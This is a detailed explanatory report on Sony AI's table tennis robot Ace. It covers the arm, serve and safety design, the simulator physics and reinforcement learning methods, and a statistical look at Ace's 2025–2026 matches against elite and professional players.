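In the 22-metre-per-second test, the racket lagged up to 12.8 cm behind its target. That is almost the full width of the racket's face and could make Ace miss the ball if uncorrected. But the lag comes mostly from a steady delay of just under 6 milliseconds, which the team built into the simulator so that the policy learns to allow for it. Mukai and colleagues also compared the simulated joints with the real ones over about 62 seconds of recorded strokes. They estimated that the differences produced an average error of 0.56 mm at the racket, well below their goal of 4 mm.

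The estimate may be too favourable because it relies on joint positions measured at the motors, where sensors cannot detect a link bending further along the arm. Torrente and colleagues give such bending as one possible reason some serves that worked in simulation failed on the real robot.

### The serving cup

A cup in the racket's handle lets Ace toss and hit the ball with the same arm. Before a serve, a feeder in the corner of the court places a ball in the cup. The arm moves to its starting position with the racket at a constant tilt so the ball doesn't roll out. It then swings upwards to release the ball and brings the racket round to hit it as it falls. The team based the toss on recordings of people tossing a ball with one arm and adapted the movement to Ace's joints.

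After the toss, Ace carries out a stroke planned in advance and does not correct it for the ball's actual path, so the toss has to be consistent. When Torrente and colleagues repeated one toss 15 times, the ball's position 0.7 seconds after release varied by about 1 cm in each direction. They attribute the variation to vibrations in the robot and small air currents in the room.

In a separate test, the tossed ball left its expected path in 16 of the failed serves, often in mid-flight with nothing touching it. The researchers suspect turbulence from the racket blade, which is very close to the cup. A person tosses the ball from the free hand, so the racket is less likely to disturb the air around it.

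### Safety beside a person

At 22 metres per second, a 180 g racket has about 44 joules of kinetic energy, around 80 times that of a table tennis ball at 20 metres per second, and the arm's moving links add more. Early players wore helmets, pads and glasses. The team dropped some of this gear after safety certification, but Spranger did not name the certifying body or the standard.

Keeping players away from the robot provides much of the protection during matches. Players may not enter Ace's side of the court, and they do not change ends between games as they would against a person. Mukai and colleagues cite both as examples of the team's safety changes to ITTF rules. A screen shows the opponent whether the robot is preparing or ready to play. The planning software checks every serve for collisions before the robot performs it.

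Torrente and colleagues state that the matches posed no risk to the players. This is a strong claim, because the robot's racket can reach the net and an opponent may lean over the table to return a short ball. Only the net and the rule that each stays on their own side then separate them.

### How Ace differs from a human arm

A human arm has about seven degrees of freedom from shoulder to wrist, one more than Ace's six rotating joints. Ace's slides move the arm around as legs move a player, but only within the 3.6 m square. A person can run further back to return a smash or well out to the side to reach a wide ball.

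The arm is symmetrical, so Ace has no separate forehand and backhand. It waits with the racket pointing away from the table and can swing to either side equally well. Human players have to choose between two different strokes, and a ball aimed at the body can leave them in position for neither. Miu Hirano, the Olympic medallist who played Ace in April 2026, said it seemed to be waiting for the ball whether she played to the side or the middle. She also said its shots were hard to predict because it moves quickly into place, stops and then hits, as strong human players do.

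Sony AI describes the arm's reach and acceleration as human-level, and Spranger told O'Brien that the aim was to make Ace comparable to a skilled athlete. The measured racket speed of 22 metres per second supports this comparison, since it is only slightly above that of elite players' smashes. Mukai and colleagues argue that much more powerful hardware would make matches less exciting. They think that with more match data and better training, the present arm could beat the world's top-ranked man, but that players at that level might adapt to it.

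## How Ace learned to rally and serve in simulation

During a rally, a policy that Sony AI trained in a simulator sends commands to Ace's joints. For the training to carry over to a real table, the simulator has to reproduce the ball's flight, its bounce off the table and its rebound from the racket. In *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the equations for all three. They started from the models used in the *Nature* study and refined them with data from 277 games Ace played against amateurs, elite players and professionals.

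Simulator errors do more harm in table tennis than in a factory because an opponent can exploit them. If the simulator models one kind of ball incorrectly, the policy will mishandle that ball every time, and a good player who notices will keep playing it.

### The flight of the ball

Three forces act on the ball in the air: gravity, drag, and the Magnus force, which makes a spinning ball curve. Together they determine its acceleration a:

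m a = m g − ½ Cd ρ A |v| v − Cm ρ V (v × ω)

Here m is the ball's mass, v its velocity, ω its spin, A its cross-section and V its volume, g is gravity, and ρ is the air density. The drag coefficient Cd and the Magnus coefficient Cm scale the drag and Magnus forces. The cross product v × ω makes the Magnus force point at right angles to both the direction of flight and the spin axis, so topspin pushes the ball down and sidespin pushes it sideways.

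Drag grows roughly with the square of the ball's speed. In air with a density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre, the drag on a ball without spin is about a tenth of its weight at 2.5 metres per second and about four times its weight at 17.5 metres per second. At the higher speed, the ball slows by more than 3 metres per second in a tenth of a second.

Simulators often treat the coefficients as constants. *Optimal Stroke Learning with Policy Gradient Approach for Robotic Table Tennis* (2021), for example, uses a drag coefficient of 0.4 for every shot. Conti and colleagues instead found the coefficients that best reproduced each recorded flight, then looked for a pattern across the flights. Both coefficients depended on the ball's Reynolds number and its spin ratio:

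Re = 2 r v / ν and Sp = r ω / v

The Reynolds number compares the momentum of the moving air with its stickiness (viscosity, ν). For a ball of fixed radius r in ordinary air, it simply rises in proportion to speed. The spin ratio is the speed of the ball's surface, due to spin, divided by its speed of flight. As the spin ratio rises, the fitted drag coefficient first climbs to a peak, then drops to a low point and partly recovers:

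| Speed (metres per second) | Drag coefficient without spin | Peak | Low point | At a spin ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 12.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 17.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

A ball moving at 17.5 metres per second has the least drag when it spins at about 117 revolutions per second. The drag is then about a fifth lower than without spin.

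The Magnus coefficient falls so steeply with spin that, over part of the range, a ball with more spin curves less. For a topspin ball at 17 metres per second, the fitted downward Magnus force is about twice the ball's weight at 65 revolutions per second, drops to about one and a half times its weight at 100, and returns to about twice its weight at 145. In a simulator with a constant Magnus coefficient, the force would grow in proportion to spin, and a policy trained there would misjudge heavy topspin. Conti and colleagues report that their coefficients broadly agree with earlier experiments and airflow calculations.

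The median error in the ball's position during a flight was 8.1 mm with the new model, 9.7 mm with the model from the *Nature* study, and 15.8 mm with a widely used model that Nakashima and colleagues published in 2011. These figures may make the new model look somewhat better than it is. The team left out flights that differed from the fitted model by more than 20 mm, which it considered mostly labelling mistakes. It also fitted the new model to this set of games, while the *Nature* model came from other data.

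### Too much drag on the fastest shots

The earlier model overestimated drag on very fast shots, which the team noticed only when Ace began to play stronger opponents. Dürr told Sony AI that with harder smashes, "the model predicts the ball will descend quicker than it actually does."

Such an error could arise if a simulator used the drag table's slow-ball coefficient of 0.55 for every shot. After 0.15 seconds, it would place a ball that started at 17.5 metres per second about 5 cm short of its real position if the ball had no spin, and about 12 cm short if it had the topspin that reduces drag most. Weaker players hit few balls this fast, so the problem would be hard to notice in their matches.

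An error in the simulated drag also affects Ace's own shots, because the policy learns strokes that send the real ball past the end of the table. Dürr said this happens with Ace's most extreme smashes, where the ball lands on the table in simulation but "in reality, it flies too far."

The new model has lower drag at high speed, but it is still based on little data from the fastest balls. Above 17.5 metres per second, Conti and colleagues extrapolate linearly from slower balls, up to about 30 metres per second. They argue that such flights are too short for a small error in drag to build up. This is reasonable for small errors, but the team discovered its earlier mistake on these same shots, and the published results do not give a separate error for them.

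### The bounce off the table

When the ball lands, friction acts on its underside. For a ball that travels forwards with topspin or backspin, the basic model comes down to three equations, in which a prime marks the value after the bounce:

vx′ = vx − α (vx − r ω)

ω′ = ω + 1.5 α (vx − r ω) / r

vz′ = −e vz

The forward speed is vx, the vertical speed is vz, and topspin counts as positive ω. The term vx − r ω is the slip, the speed at which the underside slides over the table. If the ball grips the table before it leaves, α is 2/5 and the slip ends at zero. If it slides throughout the bounce, α is smaller and depends on how hard the ball presses on the table:

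α = 0.25 (1 + e) |vz| / |vx − r ω|

The coefficient of restitution e is the share of vertical speed that the ball keeps when it bounces. A faster landing dents the hollow ball more and loses more energy, so the model uses e = 0.98 − 0.02 |vz|.

A ball might land at 10 metres per second forwards and 3 metres per second downwards, with topspin of 150 revolutions per second. Its surface moves at almost 19 metres per second relative to its centre, so its underside slips backwards against the table at nearly 9. According to the equations, the bounce raises its forward speed to 11.4 metres per second and reduces its spin to about 133 revolutions per second. Players call this gain in speed "kick".

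A real ball touches the table over a small area for a short time, while the equations treat the contact as instantaneous and at a single point. Conti and colleagues therefore added corrections calculated from almost 25,000 recorded bounces. They used Lasso regression, a statistical method that sets a correction to zero unless the data clearly support it. Compared with the two older models, the full table model cut the median error by about 20% for vertical speed and about 30% for one of the two horizontal components.

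### The rebound from the racket

The racket model uses similar equations, but rubber stretches sideways as the ball slips across it, then springs back and reverses the slip. In the fitted model, the share of the slip speed returned is 0.819 minus 0.010 for each metre per second of slip. A ball that slips across the rubber at 10 metres per second therefore leaves with a slip of about 7.2 metres per second in the opposite direction, whereas a table can at most bring the slip to zero. This lets a racket change a ball's spin much more than a table can.

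A small neural network then corrects the outgoing velocity and spin. It takes eight numbers as input: three for the ball's velocity relative to the racket, three for its relative spin and two for the point of contact. The team trained it on about 11,000 hits by Ace. For a hit unlike those in the training data, the network can produce very inaccurate corrections, so the simulator reduces the correction and relies more on the equations.

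To test the racket and flight models together, Conti and colleagues took the last measurement before Ace hit each ball and predicted where the shot would land. The median error was 15 cm, compared with 37 cm for the 2011 model. A quarter of the predictions were off by more than about 25 cm. The table is 152.5 cm wide, so the improved model is accurate enough for aiming at the left, middle or right, but not for reliably hitting a spot near the edge.

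Most of this error comes from the racket, since the flight model is usually accurate to within 2 cm. Predictions are worst for hits more than 5 cm from the racket's centre, where the ball may touch the raised logo on the rubber, an edge, or unevenly stretched rubber. The policy does not yet control where on the racket the ball lands.

The racket's position is also uncertain, because the team calculates it from sensors at the motors. Conti and colleagues estimate that bending, calibration and manufacturing errors can put the racket off by about 8 mm and 0.7 degrees. A shot that left 0.7 degrees off course would land about 40 cm from where it was aimed, in the geometry Mukai and colleagues used to set their accuracy target. Measuring the racket's position directly, which Conti and colleagues propose as a next step, might help as much as a better model of the rubber. Their racket model also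 fits only one combination of blade, rubber and ball, so the team would have to refit it for different equipment.

### What the policy learns to maximise

Each simulated attempt starts from a moment in recorded human play, according to Sony AI. The simulator calculates the ball's path from its position, speed and spin at that moment. It gives the policy slightly inaccurate and delayed readings, like those from Ace's real sensors. The policy turns them into commands for the joints, and the simulator calculates how the arm responds, including a delay of up to 3 milliseconds in each joint. If the racket meets the ball, the simulator follows the return and the program calculates a reward, which is higher if the ball lands on the opponent's side.

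Recorded play is a better starting point than random speeds and spins, which would include many balls that nobody hits and too few of those that good players prefer. Mukai and colleagues report that training also uses a mirror image of the data. Because the arm is symmetrical, a ball to the left can then double as practice for one to the right.

The aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

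J(π) = E[ r0 + γ r1 + γ² r2 + … ]

Here r0, r1 and so on are the rewards at successive moments. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over many attempts, with different balls and different errors in the readings.

Bi and colleagues trained a policy for a Sony AI robot with an algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic, which adds a bonus for randomness:

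J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (rt + β H(π)) ]

The entropy H is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, and β sets the size of the bonus. Without the bonus, training could converge on the first stroke that works and miss better ones. Bi and colleagues do not say whether Ace used this policy in its matches.

The reward does not require any particular swing. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) calls the method "model-free" reinforcement learning, meaning the policy does not use a physics model to plan its movements. The simulator uses such a model only to generate the practice balls and work out what happens to them.

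### One shot at a time, or playing against itself?

Descriptions of the training differ on what happens in a simulated attempt. Spranger told Sony AI that "the robot plays against itself to improve." Robohub's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* also mentions self-play, over millions of virtual rallies. eWeek says Ace spent 3,000 hours playing against itself, but gives no source for the number. The two figures are roughly compatible, since 3,000 hours at one shot per second would be almost 11 million shots.

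Bi and colleagues, by contrast, trained their policy "entirely on single shots". The project page describes starting from recorded human play, which also fits single shots better than matches between two copies of the robot. A program that plays whole rallies against itself can learn to set up a winning shot several strokes ahead, but training on single returns doesn't reward this unless the designers build it into the reward.

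Training on separate shots needs far less computation per lesson, and other researchers have simplified the problem further. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, whose system finds the ball with event cameras alone, treat each return as a single decision. The program receives the ball's position and velocity at the moment of contact, chooses the racket's angle and gets a reward based on where the ball lands. An earlier project of this kind needed about 200,000 simulated attempts. Ace's policy has a harder task because it must also move the joints throughout the stroke.

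This constant control lets Ace change a swing that has already begun. AIhub describes Ace suddenly changing course to return a ball that clipped the net, a situation that is rare and hard to simulate. The policy can probably handle this because the ball still has a position, velocity and spin after the clip, and these may resemble those of a ball it has practised against.

Sources differ on how often Ace revises its stroke. Sony AI gives a control rate of 1,000 times a second, while Robohub reports that Ace generates a new trajectory every few tens of milliseconds. These can both be right if the policy plans a short stretch of movement and the control computer divides it into commands one millisecond apart. With a new plan every 30 milliseconds, Ace could revise its stroke about eight times while the ball is in the air for a quarter of a second.

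### The privileged critic

A score at the end of a stroke does not show which of the many commands before it were good ones. Training therefore uses a second neural network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. After each step, the program moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

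Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

(Soft Actor-Critic also includes the randomness bonus in this estimate.) The program then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, so the policy gets useful feedback throughout the stroke.

During Ace's training, the policy network receives only the imperfect readings o and chooses an action a = π(o). The critic network receives perfect information from the simulator, including the ball's exact state s, and estimates Q(s, a). Sony AI calls it a privileged critic because this information would not be available in a real match. The policy does not need the critic after training.

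Suppose the readings show topspin of 60 revolutions per second in two attempts, but the true figure is 80 in one and 40 in the other. The same stroke sends the first ball long and the second into the net. A critic that received only the readings would have the same input for both attempts and could learn only their average result. The privileged critic also receives the true spin, so it can learn why each shot failed and give the policy a more precise correction. Over many attempts, these corrections lead the policy to the stroke that works best for a reading of 60, given the usual error in such readings.

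Any clue that helps distinguish the two balls is also useful to the policy. If the path curves more than the spin reading suggests, a policy that takes both into account will earn more reward. Combining imperfect measurements like this is called sensor fusion, and engineers usually write a separate program for it. Dürr said Ace's policy learned to do it, and to anticipate the ball's path, during training.

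The idea came from GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing program for the video game *Gran Turismo*. Dürr had seen a version of it work there but did not expect it to work on a physical robot. "I didn't believe in the privileged-critic approach at the beginning," he recalled. One reason for doubt is that a critic with perfect information may give a high score to a stroke that succeeds only if the robot has the exact spin. The policy lacks that information, so training may push it toward strokes it cannot play reliably. On a real robot, sensor errors and delays widen this gap in information between the two networks.

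Internal experiments changed his mind. Sony AI's account gives no figures for them, so it does not show how much worse Ace would play with an ordinary critic.

### What happens when the predictions are wrong

Bi and colleagues tested how much the return rate depends on predicting the ball correctly. Their policy receives forecasts of the ball's position, velocity and spin a little over a tenth of a second ahead. In training, a simple physics simulator supplied these forecasts. For the test, the researchers replayed real shots and compared the simulator's forecasts with those from a neural network trained on recordings of real balls, without retraining the policy.

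| Replayed shots | Returned with physics forecasts | Returned with learned forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rally shots by university players | 80 | 146 |
| 200 rally shots by professionals | 81 | 117 |
| 100 serves by both groups | 68 | 76 |

Better forecasts raised the return rate against university players from 40% to 73% with the same policy. The returns were also faster and had more spin. The gains were smaller with forecasts about 175 milliseconds ahead, and almost disappeared for serves (68 returns against 67).

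The experiment shows that physics errors alone can make a policy miss a large share of its returns. Learned forecasts might not improve Ace by the same amount, because the test's simulator used constant values for drag and for the bounce, which made it much cruder than the models of Conti and colleagues. The learned forecasts also required about 100,000 recorded ball paths, roughly half from matches between people and half from a ball-throwing machine.

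### Choosing a shot and playing it

Most of Ace's reinforcement learning trains skill, meaning the control of a single stroke. A separate part of the software samples a skill for each shot and passes it to the policy, which has to carry it out.

In the *Nature* matches, Ace varied its play by drawing on a bank of different policy networks. For the 2026 matches, Sony AI replaced the bank with one network that has nine skills, one for each combination of aim (left, middle or right) and spin (topspin, backspin or free). Several layers of the network receive the chosen skill as an extra input. Bi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which one network learns to pursue many goals because it receives the goal along with the readings.

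A single network can use what it learns about reaching a ball for all nine skills, which separate networks would each have to learn from scratch. Choosing randomly among the skills also makes Ace harder to predict. If it chose the three aims equally often, an opponent guessing the direction would be right a third of the time.

However, sampling is a limited form of tactics. A human player might notice that an opponent is slow to reach wide balls and keep hitting wide, or play two short balls to set up a long one. Sony AI does not describe any part of Ace that learns such patterns during a match.

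### Larger networks and a reward for moving early

For 2026, the team roughly doubled the policy network to about 4.5 million weights and made the critic about eight times larger, at about 51.5 million. The policy must finish its calculations during a rally, which limits its size, but the critic runs only during training and can be much slower. The larger networks earned substantially more reward in simulation. Sony AI credits "recent advances" in scaling up networks for reinforcement learning, but does not name the research or the method it used.

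The team also added harder shots to the simulator, taken from the *Nature* matches and from internal sessions with professionals. These balls left Ace less time to react, so the team introduced a reward for getting into position early. In outline, it has this form:

early-movement reward ∝ dexterity × time from bounce to hit / base movement from bounce to hit

Dexterity here means how well the arm can move at the moment of contact. The reward is small if the base has to slide a long way after the bounce, so the policy can get a larger reward by sliding towards the ball before it bounces and leaving the rest of the time for the stroke. This also counteracts Ace's tendency, from earlier training, to hit the ball very soon after the bounce.

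Sony AI has not published results that isolate the effect of the larger networks or the new reward from its other changes for 2026.

### Searching for serves

A serve does not depend on an incoming ball, so Ace can prepare it in advance. The team therefore searches for serves separately instead of training the rally policy to produce them. Each candidate serve combines a toss, adapted from recordings of people, with a planned stroke.

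For the *Nature* matches, the team used a genetic algorithm to search for serves with high speed and spin. This type of algorithm, loosely based on natural selection, generally scores many candidates, keeps the best, then combines and slightly alters them to produce the next generation. The team tested the best serves on the real robot and removed those that failed.

The genetic algorithm needed many simulated serves, so for 2026 the team switched to Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of which serves are likely to be good and uses it to choose which to simulate next. Sony AI's version favours serves that the model predicts will be competitive and that differ from those already tried. Variety matters because an opponent can get used to even an excellent serve after seeing it several times. An evolutionary search still proposes the candidates, but the model now does much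 of the selection before any are simulated.

The other main change was to test each stroke with a range of tosses and keep the strokes that work with most of them. The earlier search used the same toss in every simulation, although the real ball's position varies by about a centimetre from one toss to the next. A stroke that barely brushes the ball may therefore produce a superb serve in simulation but miss in reality. Sony AI reports that far fewer serves failed on the real robot after the change, though it gives no number. The team also mirrored every serve so that Ace could serve from both the left and right sides of the court.

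### How much of the training was really simulated

Sony AI says that Ace's control system was "trained entirely in simulation". This is accurate in the narrow sense that the rally policy's weights changed only in simulation. Mukai and colleagues confirm that the same approach produced the policies that played the professionals.

The simulation relies heavily on data from real table tennis. The latest flight model is based on almost 58,000 recorded ball flights, and the racket model is based on Ace's own hits. Recordings of the real arm determined how the simulated joints respond. Human players supplied the starting points for the practice shots, and tests on the real robot determined which serves Ace could use in a match.

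The cycle of matches and retraining also improved the physics models. More accurate sensors revealed errors in them, and stronger opponents hit faster balls with more spin than the team had been able to record earlier. Through this process the team found and corrected the error in drag, which extra practice in the old simulator would not have revealed.

Before Ace faced ranked professionals in 2026, its policy had practised against shots recorded from other professionals. According to Sony AI, none of the ranked professionals had played Ace before.

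## The April 2025 matches reported in Nature

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals at Sony's headquarters in Tokyo. Sony had trained Ace's rally policy only in simulation, so these matches tested how well the training carried over to strong opponents on a real table.

### The players and the court

Sony AI names the elite players as Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi. The professionals were Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. All five elite players had played in national tournaments, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026). SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* instead mentions regional or national championships, which would cover a wider range of ability.

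Abe, Sasaki, Igarashi, Ando and Sone had never played Ace before that month, but Akagawa had. Sony AI's player list shows Saeki only in the April and December 2025 tournaments. At least five of the seven opponents therefore had to get used to the robot's serves and timing during the matches, which probably helped Ace. Their shots were also new to Ace, but it could measure each ball's spin directly and did not need to learn how a particular opponent disguises it.

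Two umpires from the Japanese Table Tennis Association judged the games on the full-sized court, with a standard table, ball and racket. Only the robot had special equipment. John Billingsley, the pioneer of robot table tennis contests, told O'Brien that Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques" and that its cameras make it hard for a two-eyed human to stand a chance. The cameras are an advantage, but people won 12 of the 20 games in April, so the results do not support his claim about human players' chances.

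Mayuka Taira, the professional who appears most often in Sony AI's publicity, first played Ace in December 2025, so she was not one of the seven players in the April matches. Sony AI's main article about the project opens with one of her smashes and includes several photographs of her.

### Results

| Opponents | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five elite players | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 | Best of three |
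| Two professionals | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 | Best of five |

JST and SlashGear give the same game counts. The Inquirer reports that the two matches against professionals were best of five. They lasted seven games in total, and two best-of-three matches can last at most six. The five matches against elite players must have been shorter, because five best-of-five matches would need at least 15 games. If all five had the same format, it was best of three.

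The game totals also show how close the matches were. Ace needed six games to win its three matches, so its seventh came in a match it lost. The elite players needed four games for their two wins, so their other two came in matches they lost. Ace therefore won one match 2–0 and two 2–1, and lost one 1–2 and one 0–2. Three of the five matches went to a deciding game, and Ace won two of them. If it had lost one of those two, it would have lost three of the five matches.

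Ace played seven games against the professionals, so it must have lost one match 3–0 and the other 3–1. Sony AI later wrote that Ace won its "first game against a professional player" in December 2025. The company evidently meant a match, since Ace had already taken a game from a professional in April.

### Points from the serve

According to Sony AI, Ace won 16 points against the elite players with serves they failed to return, and the players won eight points this way against Ace. If the 13 games were close, they would have contained roughly 240 points, with each side serving about 120 times. On that estimate, Ace won about 13% of its serves outright and its opponents about 7%.

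The eight-point difference is about 0.6 points per game, which is useful when games are close. But the sample is small. If each direct point had been equally likely to go to either side, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur about 15% of the time.

Ace likely had two advantages here. The team had searched for serves with high speed and spin, and at least three of the five elite players had never faced them. Opponents also gain little by disguising the spin on their own serves, because Ace reads it from the ball's logo. The count does not show how much each advantage contributed, and Ace's overall advantage might shrink once opponents have seen its serves many times.

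### Which rules applied

Sony AI, JST and Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* refer to ITTF rules, but Nature Asia names the rules of the Japanese professional league. At 10–10, ITTF rules require a two-point lead to win the game, while under the league's rules the next point wins it, except in the deciding game.

The April 2025 matches probably followed the league's version of the rules, because Sony AI wrote that its 2026 matches, which had 11–10 scores, complied with official rules "as in the original Nature publication".

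A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the stronger player wins each point with probability p, regardless of who serves. From 10–10, the chances of winning the game are:

league rule: p

ITTF rule: p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

If the stronger player has a 55% chance of winning each point, they win from 10–10 in 55% of cases under the league rule and about 60% under the ITTF rule. But only about 16% of games between these players would reach 10–10. Overall, the stronger player would win 67.9% of games under the league rule and 68.7% under the ITTF rule, so the choice of rule would rarely change a result.

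The single point at 10–10 also gives a small advantage to its server, who in the usual serving order is the player who served first in that game. Under the ITTF rule, each player instead serves once after 10–10 before the game can end.

The T.League's 6–6 start to deciding games could have had a larger effect, because a shorter game gives the stronger player less chance to pull ahead. In the same model, the stronger player wins 69% of full-length deciding games under the ITTF rule but only 63% of those that start at 6–6. Three of the elite matches went to a deciding game, but Sony AI did not say in its announcements whether those games started at 6–6 or 0–0.

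The length of the matches does not show which rulebook the team followed. Ace's matches against the professionals were best of five, as are the league's singles matches. The league's doubles matches are best of three. ITTF rules allow any odd number of games.

Ace cannot fully follow either rulebook. The ITTF laws reprinted by Table Tennis England define striking the ball as touching it with a racket "held in the hand", or with the racket hand below the wrist, and Ace has no hands. Its one-armed serve and the fixed ends are also exceptions. "Official rules" therefore fairly describes the table, the equipment and the scoring, with exceptions for the robot's body. On a strict reading of Sony's claim, these exceptions matter more than the scoring at 10–10.

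### What so few matches can show

Ace won 60% of its matches against elite players, but its true win rate against such players could be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of win rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. In the exact version of this calculation, the lower limit is the win rate at which Ace would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time. For three or more wins in five matches, it solves:

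10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025

The solution is p = 0.147. The upper limit is the win rate at which Ace would win three matches or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 5p⁴(1 − p) − p⁵ = 0.025

This gives p = 0.947. The same method produces the other intervals:

| Result | Observed win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 matches against elite players | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| 7 of 13 games against elite players | 54% | 25% to 81% |
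| 0 of 2 matches against professionals | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 1 of 7 games against professionals | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |

The exact method tends to give wider intervals than necessary. Wilson's method, a common approximation, gives 23% to 88% for the elite matches and 29% to 77% for the elite games. The intervals from both methods include win rates well below and well above 50%.

If Ace and the elite players had been equally good, Ace would still have had a 50% chance of winning at least three of the five matches, and the same chance of winning at least seven of 13 games. The results therefore provide no real evidence that Ace was better than the average elite player. Ace would have to win 60% of about 110 matches to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from an even contest in this way.

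The game results add less information than their larger number suggests. If Ace has a probability g of winning each game, its chance of winning a best-of-three match is:

g² (3 − 2g)

With g at 7/13, this is 56%, or an expected 2.8 wins in five matches. The match score is almost exactly what we would expect from the game score, so it adds little evidence. In the point model used above, a 54% chance of winning a game corresponds to winning only about 51% of points.

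The calculations also assume that every match or game is an independent trial with the same chance of success. This is unrealistic, because several games against one player partly measure how well Ace copes with that player's style. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, told Sony AI that a new opponent can reveal hidden flaws, and that warm-up, fatigue and confidence also affect results. Victas, Sony AI's partner, recruited the players, so they were not a random sample of players who meet the definition of elite. The intervals therefore probably understate the uncertainty about how Ace would do against other elite players.

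The results of the five matches make it very unlikely that Ace was badly outclassed and won by luck. If it had only a 10% chance of winning each match, it would win three or more out of five less than 1% of the time. Ace was also a large advance on earlier robots, which had mostly rallied cooperatively or played amateurs, because it could win matches against players who train 20 hours a week.

The results are only weak evidence that professionals were harder for Ace to beat than elite players. Ace won eight of its 20 games overall. If it had been equally likely to win a game against either group, it would still have won at most one of its seven games against professionals about 11% of the time. A real difference is plausible, though, because professionals are generally stronger and their longer matches gave them more time to work out how Ace plays.

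### What peer review adds

The April 2025 results are more reliable than a company announcement alone because *Nature* has outside specialists review a manuscript before publishing it. These reviewers can question the methods, ask for further analysis and object to conclusions that go beyond the evidence. The published results also include both of Ace's defeats by professionals, which a company could easily have left out of a promotional video.

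Peer reviewers normally work from the manuscript and the data submitted with it, without attending the matches or running the robot. Sony AI built Ace, hosted the matches and, with help from Victas, analysed the results. The umpires judged the points independently, but their decisions do not show whether the opponents were typical or the analysis was sound.

The match scores depend less on trusting Sony AI than the other evidence does, because seven named players and the umpires know who won and any of them could dispute a false score. Detailed measurements, such as how often Ace returned balls with a given spin, are much harder for outsiders to check because they require the company's recordings. The count of direct points from the serve is easier to check than those measurements but harder than the scores, since repeating it requires full video of the matches.

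Outsiders would also need to know how the team chose the matches it included. Sony AI's player list refers to "assessments" as well as tournaments in April 2025. There is no sign that the team left out unfavourable matches, but a complete list of that month's sessions, or a plan published beforehand, would remove the doubt.

Only the matches in the study were peer reviewed, and Sony AI's publicity sometimes does not clearly distinguish them from other matches. In its main article, Sony AI says the research in *Nature* introduces a system capable of beating professionals, and on its project page it mentions a victory over a professional just before linking to the study. That victory came in December 2025, after the team had submitted the manuscript.

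## The matches against professionals from December 2025 to April 2026

Ace lost to both professionals it played in April 2025. It beat one professional in December 2025 and seven others between February and April 2026. Nearly everything known about these later matches comes from Sony AI, and the results have not been peer reviewed. The company announced only who won in December, but it published the score of every game for the 2026 matches.

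### December 2025

In its April 2026 press release, Sony AI reported that Ace had played four new opponents in December 2025, two elite and two professional. It beat both elite players and one of the professionals. AP also reported that Ace beat all but one of the four.

The two professionals were Mayuka Taira, who reached the women's singles final at the 2019 US Open, and Kazuhiro Yoshimura. Dunham writes that Taira lost a match to Ace in December, so Yoshimura must be the professional who beat the robot. Neither Dunham nor Sony AI gives a score for either match. The press release does not state how long the December matches were or who umpired them.

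The count of three opponents beaten out of four does not cover the whole December tournament. Sony AI's project page lists four elite players who took part that month. Honoka Nozaki and Haruki Maehara were playing Ace for the first time, while Akito Saeki and Rui Takenaka had played it before. The "four new players" were presumably Taira, Yoshimura, Nozaki and Maehara. The press release gives no results for Saeki and Takenaka, although Dunham reports that Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace. The published December results therefore seem to cover only players who had never had a chance to get used to the robot.

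### Eight professionals in early 2026

One win over a professional did not show whether Ace could beat such players regularly. The team aimed to beat a world-ranked professional by the time *Nature* published the study in April 2026. It improved the motors, the simulator, the policy network and the serves, then invited eight professionals who had never played Ace.

Sony AI published the results in June 2026. All the matches were best of three games.

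| Opponent | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | External umpires | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 17 February | 195th (2017) | None | No | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 6 |
| Shiomi (woman) | 26 February | 32nd (2018) | None | No | 3 of 4 (75%) | 7 of 10 |
| Ono (man) | 4 March | 296th (2025) | 357th | No | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 6 |
| Shiomi (woman) | 18 March | 32nd (2018) | None | No | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 4 |
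| Okano (man) | 18 March | 179th (2026) | 193rd | No | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 4 |
| Miyuu Kihara (woman) | 25 March | 13th (2022) | 26th | Yes | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 7 |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 25 March | 99th (2017) | None | Yes | 1 of 3 (33%) | 3 of 7 |
| Igarashi (man) | 25 March | 211th (2026) | 223rd | Yes | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 5 |
| Miu Hirano (woman) | 21 April | 5th (2017) | 31st | Yes | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 4 |

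In total, Ace won 17 of 24 matches and 37 of 53 games. It beat seven of the eight professionals at least once, and only Ono won every match against it. But it lost two of its three matches against Ryuzaki and one of two against Igarashi, so "beat at least once" makes those results sound better than they were. (This Igarashi is not Miyuki Igarashi, the elite player from the April 2025 matches.)

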